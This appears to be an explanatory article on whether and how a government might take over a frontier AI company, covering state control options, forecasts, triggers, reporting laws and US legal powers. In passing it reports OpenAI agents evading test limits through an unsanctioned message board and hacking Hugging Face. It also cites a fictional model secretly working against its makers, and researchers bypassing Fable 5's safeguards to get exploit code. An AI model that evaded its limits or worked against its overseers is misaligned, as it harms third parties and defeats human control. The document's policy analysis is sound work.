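# Emergency nationalization of a frontier AI company during rapid capability growth

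## What is emergency nationalization, and how does it differ from other state control of AI companies?

Emergency nationalization is a government's takeover of a private company within days or weeks, in response to what it sees as a crisis. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models of their time. No government has taken one over. Officials and researchers discuss the possibility because the newest models matter for hacking, intelligence work and possibly biological weapons, and because they may start to improve so fast that a government has weeks to settle questions of control that would normally take years.

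Nationalization here means that the state takes ownership or operating control of a company. A government can run a company without owning it, or own a large block of its shares without having any say in what it does.

### What a frontier AI company owns and rents

Much of what a frontier AI company has is either stored in files or known by its employees. Its most valuable files are the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A government or a thief can take a copy and leave the company with the original, which isn't possible with a mine or a steel mill. The company also owns the code that trains and runs its models, the data it has gathered, and the records of its experiments.

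Running a frontier AI company also requires chips, data centers and power. Google DeepMind's parent company owns data centers on a huge scale, but Anthropic and OpenAI have relied largely on machines owned by cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government that took over Anthropic or OpenAI would get its cloud contracts but not the cloud companies' data centers. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud companies could become something like regulators, because a handful of them host the training, deployment and security monitoring.

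The staff also know which experiments failed, why a training run went wrong, and what to try next. Nobody has written all of this down, and transferring the company's shares to the government does not transfer that knowledge.

### What rapid capability growth means

Rapid capability growth is a period in which AI systems improve much faster than before, mainly because AI does much of the research, including writing code and proposing and running experiments. Each better model helps researchers build the next one sooner. In its extreme form, this growth is called an intelligence explosion. Much of it can happen through internal use, when a company uses models it has not released, so people outside may learn of new abilities late.

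In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes an extreme form of rapid capability growth, in which a hundred million AI systems automate AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. Two weeks of negotiation over a takeover would then cover about five months' worth of progress at the old rate, turning an ordinary question about regulation into an emergency. The scenario is hypothetical, but The Cairo Review notes that by June 2026 Anthropic had published an essay on models getting closer to improving themselves without human help.

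### Degrees of state control

Governments have many ways to control a company short of owning it. The table sets out seven, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Form of control | Who decides what the company does next | Who gets the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting | The company, which must tell the government what it is doing | The owners |
| Stop order | The company, except that the government can forbid a particular release, sale or training run | The owners, minus what the forbidden business would have earned |
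| Priority access | The company, once it has filled the government's orders | The owners, including what the government pays for its orders |
| Equity stake | The board and managers, unless the state's shares carry enough votes to overrule them | All shareholders, the state among them |
| State-appointed manager | The manager, who answers to the state | It depends on the terms; the owners keep their shares but may receive nothing |
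| Temporary possession | The government, for a limited time | It depends on the terms; the owners keep their title and can claim compensation |
| Full ownership | The government | The government, which owes the former owners payment |

The US government has already used or threatened several of these controls against AI companies. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct some private production for national defense, to order developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which amounted to a stop order. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over military use.

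The equity stake fits awkwardly in the middle of the table because a government can own part of a company without controlling it. In August 2025 the US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, worth roughly $10 billion, in return for grants the company was already due. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Malay Mail (2026). But Fortune (2025) reported that the deal gave the government no board seat and no part in running the company, so the stake gave it no power to block Intel's decisions. The government owned no part of Anthropic, yet it could still keep Fable 5, a finished product, from the company's customers.

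Appointing a state manager separates ownership from control even more sharply. This is usually done through a conservatorship, in which the owners keep their shares but lose control of the company. The United States put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship in 2008. A federal agency held the powers of the board while private investors continued to trade the shares. For years after a 2012 agreement, nearly all the profit went to the Treasury, and the private owners received no income.

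Temporary possession can look milder to people inside a company than it is in law. When President Truman's government took possession of most US steel mills in 1952, it asked the steel companies' presidents to keep running them as managers for the United States. An AI company in the same position might keep its chief executive, who would then take instructions from the government.

Only the last three rows of the table count as nationalization here, along with any equity stake large enough to direct the company. An emergency takeover is any of these done in days or weeks. The Cairo Review treats ownership as almost irrelevant, since the real contest is over who may decide that a model is safe to release. That seems right about releases but is less convincing about research, because a veto can only block what a company does. A government that wanted different experiments, or wanted the company's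 compute moved to another project, would have to order the company to act or install its own manager.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Aschenbrenner also made the best-known prediction of state intervention, writing that the US government would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) In his account, the models keep improving by leaps until something alarms US officials, such as a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon, a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs. Around 2026 or 2027, officials start to ask whether they need an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The leading companies then merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars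 for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

He drew on two precedents. In March 2020, the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its annual output. The atomic bomb took longer to get official attention. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The bomb is the closer parallel, since the Covid response shows how fast Congress can spend money, which is easier than taking over a laboratory.

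Aschenbrenner thought literal nationalization was possible, but expected something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. He considered the timing an open question. If the government noticed only in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which is the scenario for an emergency takeover, he expected far more chaos than if it had a couple of years to prepare.

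Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, two AI governance researchers, replied the same year that a single government-led project was unlikely. They expected "soft nationalization", in which state control grows through contracts, rules, access and pressure, without a change of owner. They listed thirteen groups of tools, including closer oversight, limits on who may buy a model, staff vetting, security rules and shareholdings. In their view, a government would combine as many of these as it needed to resolve its security concerns, and would turn to full ownership last.

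Their reasons were mostly the industry's size and American policymakers' tendency since the 1980s to favor private enterprise. Private investors had put more than a trillion dollars into the industry, tens of thousands of people worked in it, and several of the leading labs were closely tied to companies such as Google and Meta that were each worth over a trillion dollars.

These obstacles would discourage a moderately worried government, but it is much less clear that they would hold back one that believed a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) was a few weeks away. On the gradual view, alarm would also build up over perhaps two to five years, and each tool the government gained in that time would leave less for ownership to add. But rapid capability growth could make that period much shorter. In a scenario of high government control that Cheng and Katzke sketched, set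 in 2035, the government did buy out a company completely, a small biotech startup whose AI had made lethal viruses easy to design. Their argument therefore seems to depend largely on company size, and an independent frontier company is easier to take over than one inside Google.

So far events have followed Cheng and Katzke more closely. Something like Aschenbrenner's frightening demonstration arrived about when he expected. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release and gave it only to selected organizations. By June 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Washington's response was modest compared with a Manhattan Project. An executive order that month rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for companies to show the government their models before release.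 A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn did mention "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. When TIME asked President Trump in late September whether he would nationalize the frontier labs, he said no (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, because his predictions run to 2028 and he allowed for a project built on contracts. Soft control also doesn't rule out a later seizure. A government that already tests a company's models and has people cleared to work with it is better placed to take the company over quickly than a government that has neither.

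### The equity proposals of 2026

The most concrete American proposals for public ownership came in June 2026 and were not mainly a response to a crisis. Early that month Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, called for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. The bill's text followed on June 18. Under the bill, as summarized in *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity, in shares, 90 days after it became law. Firms with other businesses, such as Google's parent, would have to split off the AI part. The shares would go into a public fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year.

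Sanders put the fund's starting value at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the country, which matches the payment he promised. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, adds that if the companies lost value, they, not the government, would bear the losses. This is hard to follow, because a fund that owns half of a company loses half of whatever the company loses, even if it got the shares for free.

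The plan also provided for control over the company through a seven-member commission, which would vote the shares to block decisions it thought harmful. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could deadlock any shareholder vote that needed a majority, but could not win one alone. This would give it a strong veto over matters that reach shareholders, but not control of day-to-day operations such as training runs.

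Trump described a looser version on June 5. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told reporters the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making the public partners in the AI revolution. Two weeks later, the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the shares, according to Fortune (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly backed a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the equity into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children.

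Neither proposal had produced a stake by the start of October. Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in July. A person familiar with the conversations told Axios they were "very preliminary", and the hope was that other labs would give up similar stakes (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Anthropic had held no such talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). When asked in September why the government did not take shares in the labs as it had in Intel, Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

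These plans share little with an emergency takeover except the term "ownership". They were mainly about who shares in the wealth, and they covered a group of companies, whereas an emergency takeover would target the one whose models had alarmed the government. They were also slow. Even Sanders's bill, by far the more forceful of the two, needed an act of Congress, then 90 days, then seven Senate confirmations before anyone could cast a vote.

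An ownership stake could make a government less willing to intervene. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a government holding 2% of a $3 trillion company, a stake worth $60 billion. The government then has a financial reason to want the company to grow. If officials had to decide during a crisis whether to halt the company's most promising model, their decision would also affect the government's investment.

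## When would a government step in, and would it know in time?

Officials would probably need a more specific reason than general worry about AI to seize a large private company. The Cairo Review describes four triggers that could move Washington toward direct control: a capability threshold, loss of visibility, military dependence and a geopolitical shock. Theft of model weights or signs that a company is losing control of its models could also be triggers. Mild versions of several of these have already happened without a takeover.

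### What could trigger a takeover

A model crosses a capability threshold when it can do something that governments regard as dangerous in itself, such as finding unknown software vulnerabilities, making biological engineering much easier, or carrying out a long research project alone. According to the Cairo Review, this trigger is especially strong if the company admits that general release would be unsafe, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In a similar case in late 2026, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In both cases the companies came forward themselves, so officials had less reason to seize anything.

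Loss of visibility means that the government learns too late about a training run or a jump in ability, or can't evaluate a model independently. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a minor example from September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute. A takeover on these grounds could target a company that had done nothing dangerous, so demanding access would usually be a more proportionate first step.

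Military dependence builds more slowly. Once commanders rely on a model for cyber operations, targeting or early warning, they will want to be sure its supplier can't withdraw it or veto particular uses. Anthropic had this kind of dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, when it refused to support fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

The geopolitical shock could be a Chinese breakthrough, a large loophole in the controls on overseas compute, or evidence that a rival has built frontier models into its military in a way that threatens the American lead. After such a shock, officials might want a takeover to speed up development by pooling several companies' chips and researchers. If they instead feared losing control of the models, they would want nearly the opposite policy, a takeover to slow development down.

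Theft of model weights is an awkward trigger for nationalization because a takeover can't recover the stolen copy and could protect only the next model. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing weights, and users defeating a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They warned that stolen or leaked weights could seriously weaken any response, and wanted protections against this in place before companies built systems capable enough to need them.

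The clearest case so far of a company losing control of its models came in July 2026. Several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the British government what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. The incident also prompted a US House bill that, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026), would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, a power well short of taking over a company.

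A company could also miss the signs. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists in its *Updates* a three-week exercise in which two researchers found new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

### Why the decision may come in the middle of rapid growth

During rapid growth, there may be a period when the danger is visible and a takeover could still help. Before the growth begins, the evidence for a takeover consists mostly of benchmark scores, forecasts and warnings. A president who seized a company on that basis would have to fight its investors and much of the industry over a danger that might never appear. After the growth ends, there may be little left to prevent. A model might have escaped, somebody might have used it in an attack, or the company's systems might be so much better than the state's at hacking and planning that the government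 could no longer coerce the company.

A takeover is worthwhile if *pH* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of disaster without it, *H* is the harm it could still prevent, and *C* is the harm the takeover itself would do. If *C* is initially a tenth of *H*, the probability of disaster must be above 10% to justify a takeover. If officials wait until a takeover could prevent only half as much harm, that threshold rises to 20%, if *C* is unchanged. Waiting gives them a better estimate of *p*, but in a period of rapid growth the threshold could rise faster than the evidence comes in.

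Officials also might not recognize the middle when they were in it. According to the Cairo Review, there will probably be no single moment like the 1945 Trinity test, which showed that the atomic bomb worked, and researchers have no clear definition of when self-improvement takes off. Wasil and colleagues thought that scientists might not agree about the danger until an emergency was very close.

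*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, shows how a government could be fairly well informed and still wait. In February 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain shows officials a model that can triple the company's pace of algorithmic progress. Someone suggests nationalization, but others in the cabinet think it premature, and the president only adds security requirements to a defense contract. China steals the model's weights soon afterward, and military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. By August, AI is doing most of the research, and the White House finally takes the intelligence explosion seriously. It plans to use the Defense Production Act to give rival companies' data centers to OpenBrain if necessary. In October, the *New York Times* publishes a leaked memo warning that the newest model may be working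 against its makers. The government sets up a joint oversight committee but backs away from replacing the chief executive after employees protest.

This is fiction, so it is evidence only of what a group of forecasters found plausible. In it, officials first discuss nationalization before the theft, when it might have done the most for security, but reject it because nothing terrible has happened yet.

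Part of the case for acting early is that security has to be in place before a theft, and that laws, trained staff and secure buildings take far longer to arrange than an order takes to sign. Acting early also leaves time to correct mistakes. But an early seizure could wreck a leading company over a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and it would set a precedent that any later president could use against a company whose politics they disliked.

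Governments therefore seem to have good reason to prepare early, but little reason to seize a company early. Wasil and colleagues mostly recommended preparation in 2024, including regular government interviews with AI company employees, inspectors stationed inside the companies as in nuclear plants, a dedicated emergency unit, and drills. They also wanted plans that set "red lines" in advance, so that officials would not have to decide during a crisis what counts as one. These measures would cost little compared with a takeover and would be useful even if a takeover never happened.

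### What companies have to report

A red line is useful only if someone can tell when a company has crossed it, which is hard if the fastest gains come from internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before public release does not manage risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

No federal law makes a frontier AI company tell the government how quickly its research is advancing. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, ending its reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act. The 30-day review in Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. In practice, oversight is stricter than these rules suggest. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's AI task force, the "SI Force", has given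 frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Depending on the access they get, those auditors might eventually see how developers use their models internally.

Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of them dealt with transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. By early December there were three serious proposals for frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. A separate framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest to addressing internal use, because it would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy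 proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

State law goes further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

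These laws were not written to support an emergency takeover, and they have important gaps. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government secretly copied a company's weights, the company might not have to report it. A sudden acceleration in research is not an incident either, so the state would learn of it, at best, from the company's own quarterly summary. California may share incident reports with the federal government, but it doesn't have to.

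### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence about internal use therefore comes from a company that volunteered for inspection. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. But they did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

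METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of its evidence relies on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier results had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

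METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck holding progress back. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The speedup was also measured only on tasks that a computer can grade, and messier work, which includes much of research, may not have sped up as much.

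Public models alone would have given a much weaker signal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when internal models are included. Measurement may also become less reliable just when a government needs it most. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

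Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts, saying that this information could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had relied on, but readers have to take much of the case on trust.

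### What an official could have done with the public version

An official who relied on Anthropic's public account in August would have seen even less. The company wrote in its risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. An official would read "not yet 2" very differently from 1.97, even though the numerical difference is tiny.

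In May, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. So the company also thought the warning threshold mattered, but its announcement was a disclosure to investors, made three months after the August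 report.

None of this could have justified a takeover. An official reading the public version in November would have known that Anthropic was probably moving about twice as fast as before, that this estimate was uncertain, and that outside experts considered the risk from its summer models low. The official would not have seen most of the underlying evidence. Without a comparable inspection of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, they would also have had no good way to tell whether Anthropic was the right company to worry about.

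The findings were still alarming enough to justify asking for the rest. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked the company for the unredacted report on November 27. Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the material was too commercially sensitive to share, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, that commercial sensitivity was no reason not to share the report with his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

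The scenarios from 2024 and 2025 suggest why such requests may be urgent even if a takeover is not. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a company's AI had already made research two to three times faster, and the emergency began when its next system made research ten times faster. In *AI 2027*, officials find a two- or threefold speedup easy to dismiss because hiring more good researchers could have much the same effect. METR's estimate for Anthropic is at the bottom of that range, although the measures are not quite the same, and Mowshowitz puts the actual pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The acceleration that METR measured had begun around October 2025, and outsiders needed roughly a year and an invitation from the company to get a careful estimate of it.

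## What powers could a US president use at once?

No US law provides for taking over an AI company. A president who wanted to do it now would have to combine powers from older laws about defense contracts, exports, sanctions, communications networks and arms factories. Orders under some of these laws can take effect within hours. But most of the laws are better suited to stopping a company, or making it fill government orders first, than to running it.

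### What is left of the Defense Production Act

The DPA dates from the Korean War. It originally had seven parts, called titles, and three are still in force.

Title I, as published on GovInfo, the government's online archive of laws, gives the president two powers. The first is to require a company to accept orders that promote the national defense and to fill them before any others. The second is to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. Neither requires a declared emergency. The president has to make formal findings only to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Those findings are that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs without serious hardship for civilians.

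Federal agencies routinely use the priority power, including for software. For an AI company, it would mean running the military's requests to a model before everyone else's. The allocation power could matter more in a takeover, because it covers facilities such as data centers. A president might use it to move computing capacity from a cloud company's ordinary customers to a government project, much as the White House plans to do in *AI 2027*. There is little precedent for this. The government rationed aluminum and copper under Title I during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, found that presidents had otherwise barely used the allocation power since Korea, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

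Title I doesn't cover the staff, because it excludes "contracts of employment". The president can use it to order a company to deliver something, but not to order a researcher to stay and build it. It also doesn't provide for replacing the managers, so the government would have to rely on the existing ones to carry out its orders.

Title VII deals mainly with information. The president can, at their discretion, demand it from any person if it helps to administer or enforce the DPA. Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on this power. Title VII is probably the best existing tool for seeing inside AI companies, since a president could use it to demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential, which weakens the argument that disclosure would help competitors. But the maximum fine for refusing is only $10,000, according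 to the Congressional Research Service's report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is too small to deter a frontier AI company, although its executives would have to consider that refusing is a crime.

The same title provides for a reserve of industry executives whom the president can call into government service in an emergency. They might make useful temporary managers, but they are volunteers, and joining the reserve gives them no authority over any company.

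Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government lend, buy and subsidize. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under this title and become its largest shareholder, even though the title doesn't explicitly mention buying shares. A president could try something similar with an AI company, but the company would have to agree to sell.

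The old Title II came closest to what an emergency takeover would need, because it let the president requisition property. The president had to find that national defense needed the property immediately and that the government had exhausted other ways of getting it. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let this power and others over prices, wages, labor disputes and consumer credit expire in 1953, when it first renewed the DPA. Title II covered equipment, materials and facilities, so even if Congress restored it word for word, it would be much more useful for obtaining chips than research staff.

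### The DPA's December deadline

Most of the Defense Production Act's remaining provisions expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and again to September 30. This fall's stopgap spending law, which the House passed by 370 votes to 48, moved the date to December 11, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026).

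On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining another stopgap funding bill with the annual defense bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that negotiators hoped to release a text that weekend but had not agreed on the amount of military funding. Either bill could extend the Defense Production Act, as both kinds have before.

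If the Defense Production Act lapsed, part of it would remain in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that have no expiry date, including those on voluntary agreements with industry and on blocking foreign investments. But the president would lose the power to give priority orders, allocate facilities or demand information until Congress restored it. Congress could probably do that in days if it agreed there was an emergency.

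The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April. It would extend the DPA to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as letting the president use the priority and allocation powers only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill puts this condition in the subsection about controlling civilian distribution, so it might not apply to ordinary priority orders. Even if it did, it would do little to prevent an emergency takeover, because the president can declare a national emergency.

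Two other limits in the bill might matter more. As approved by the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would stop the president from controlling the civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. A government that had moved most of the country's AI chips to its own project might have to go back to Congress when that time ran out. The bill would also forbid using the DPA to buy shares if the purchase left the government with 15% or more of a company, so the government could not use Title III to buy control.

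H.R. 7688 could become law as part of the year-end package, since its supporters drafted a version in June as an amendment to the defense bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). H.R. 7688 would rename the DPA's current Title III as Title II, so a future reference to "Title II of the DPA" might mean loans and subsidies, and would not mean that Congress had brought back requisition.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

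The government came close to testing Title I on a frontier AI company in early 2026. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had agreed to limits on military use in its contract for Anthropic's model Claude, but in a January memorandum Hegseth required all Pentagon AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

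Rozenshtein argued that the legal answer depended on what the government demanded. Title I plainly allowed it to demand Claude on the usual terms ahead of other customers, and nobody disputed this.

Access without the usage limits is a harder case. The government could argue that Claude without the contract's restrictions is the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. It could then rely on the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers no customer a Claude without them. That reply matters because Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, though Commerce can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thought that neither side had a decisive argument but that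 the breadth of the allocation power favored the government.

The government's weakest possible demand is that Anthropic retrain the model itself to remove its refusals. A retrained model looks like a new product, and Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted companies to make things they don't ordinarily make. The government could argue that the DPA covers retraining because its definition of services includes developing critical technology. But when the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the FBI wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the DPA, so the Pentagon would have a stronger case. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether a company's choices in training a model are protected speech.

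The same analysis suggests how a demand for the weights might go, though they were not at issue in February. Anthropic sells the use of Claude, not copies of it, so an order to hand over the weights would look like an order for something the company doesn't supply, even though the files already exist. The government would have to rely on the allocation power and argue that weights are a "material", a question no court has decided. Getting the weights through Title I seems harder than getting unrestricted use of the model and easier than forcing the company to retrain it.

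A threat can make a company comply even if no court ever rules that the threat is lawful. Rozenshtein expected that a company facing a formal order would obey under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. He also thought Hegseth might need only a credible threat, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Anthropic did not give in to the threat. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and stopped doing business with it, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was so essential that the government had to compel it to sell. In June, Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's decision in court.

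### Export controls and the Fable 5 directive

The government found a faster tool that month in export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter. It doesn't have to declare an emergency, hold a hearing or consult the public first. According to Just Security, a law journal, Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

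Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

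Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it ordered the company to suspend all access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

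The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, so an American address or credit card wasn't enough to show that a user was allowed access. The only way to be sure of complying was to turn both models off for everyone, which Anthropic did within hours, leaving its other models on. It had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

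The two sides disagreed about whether this was justified. David Sacks, formerly the White House's top AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. An official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too. It later found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code in the report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the result is specific enough for others to check. It suggests that the technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, though it is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic handled the first warning well.

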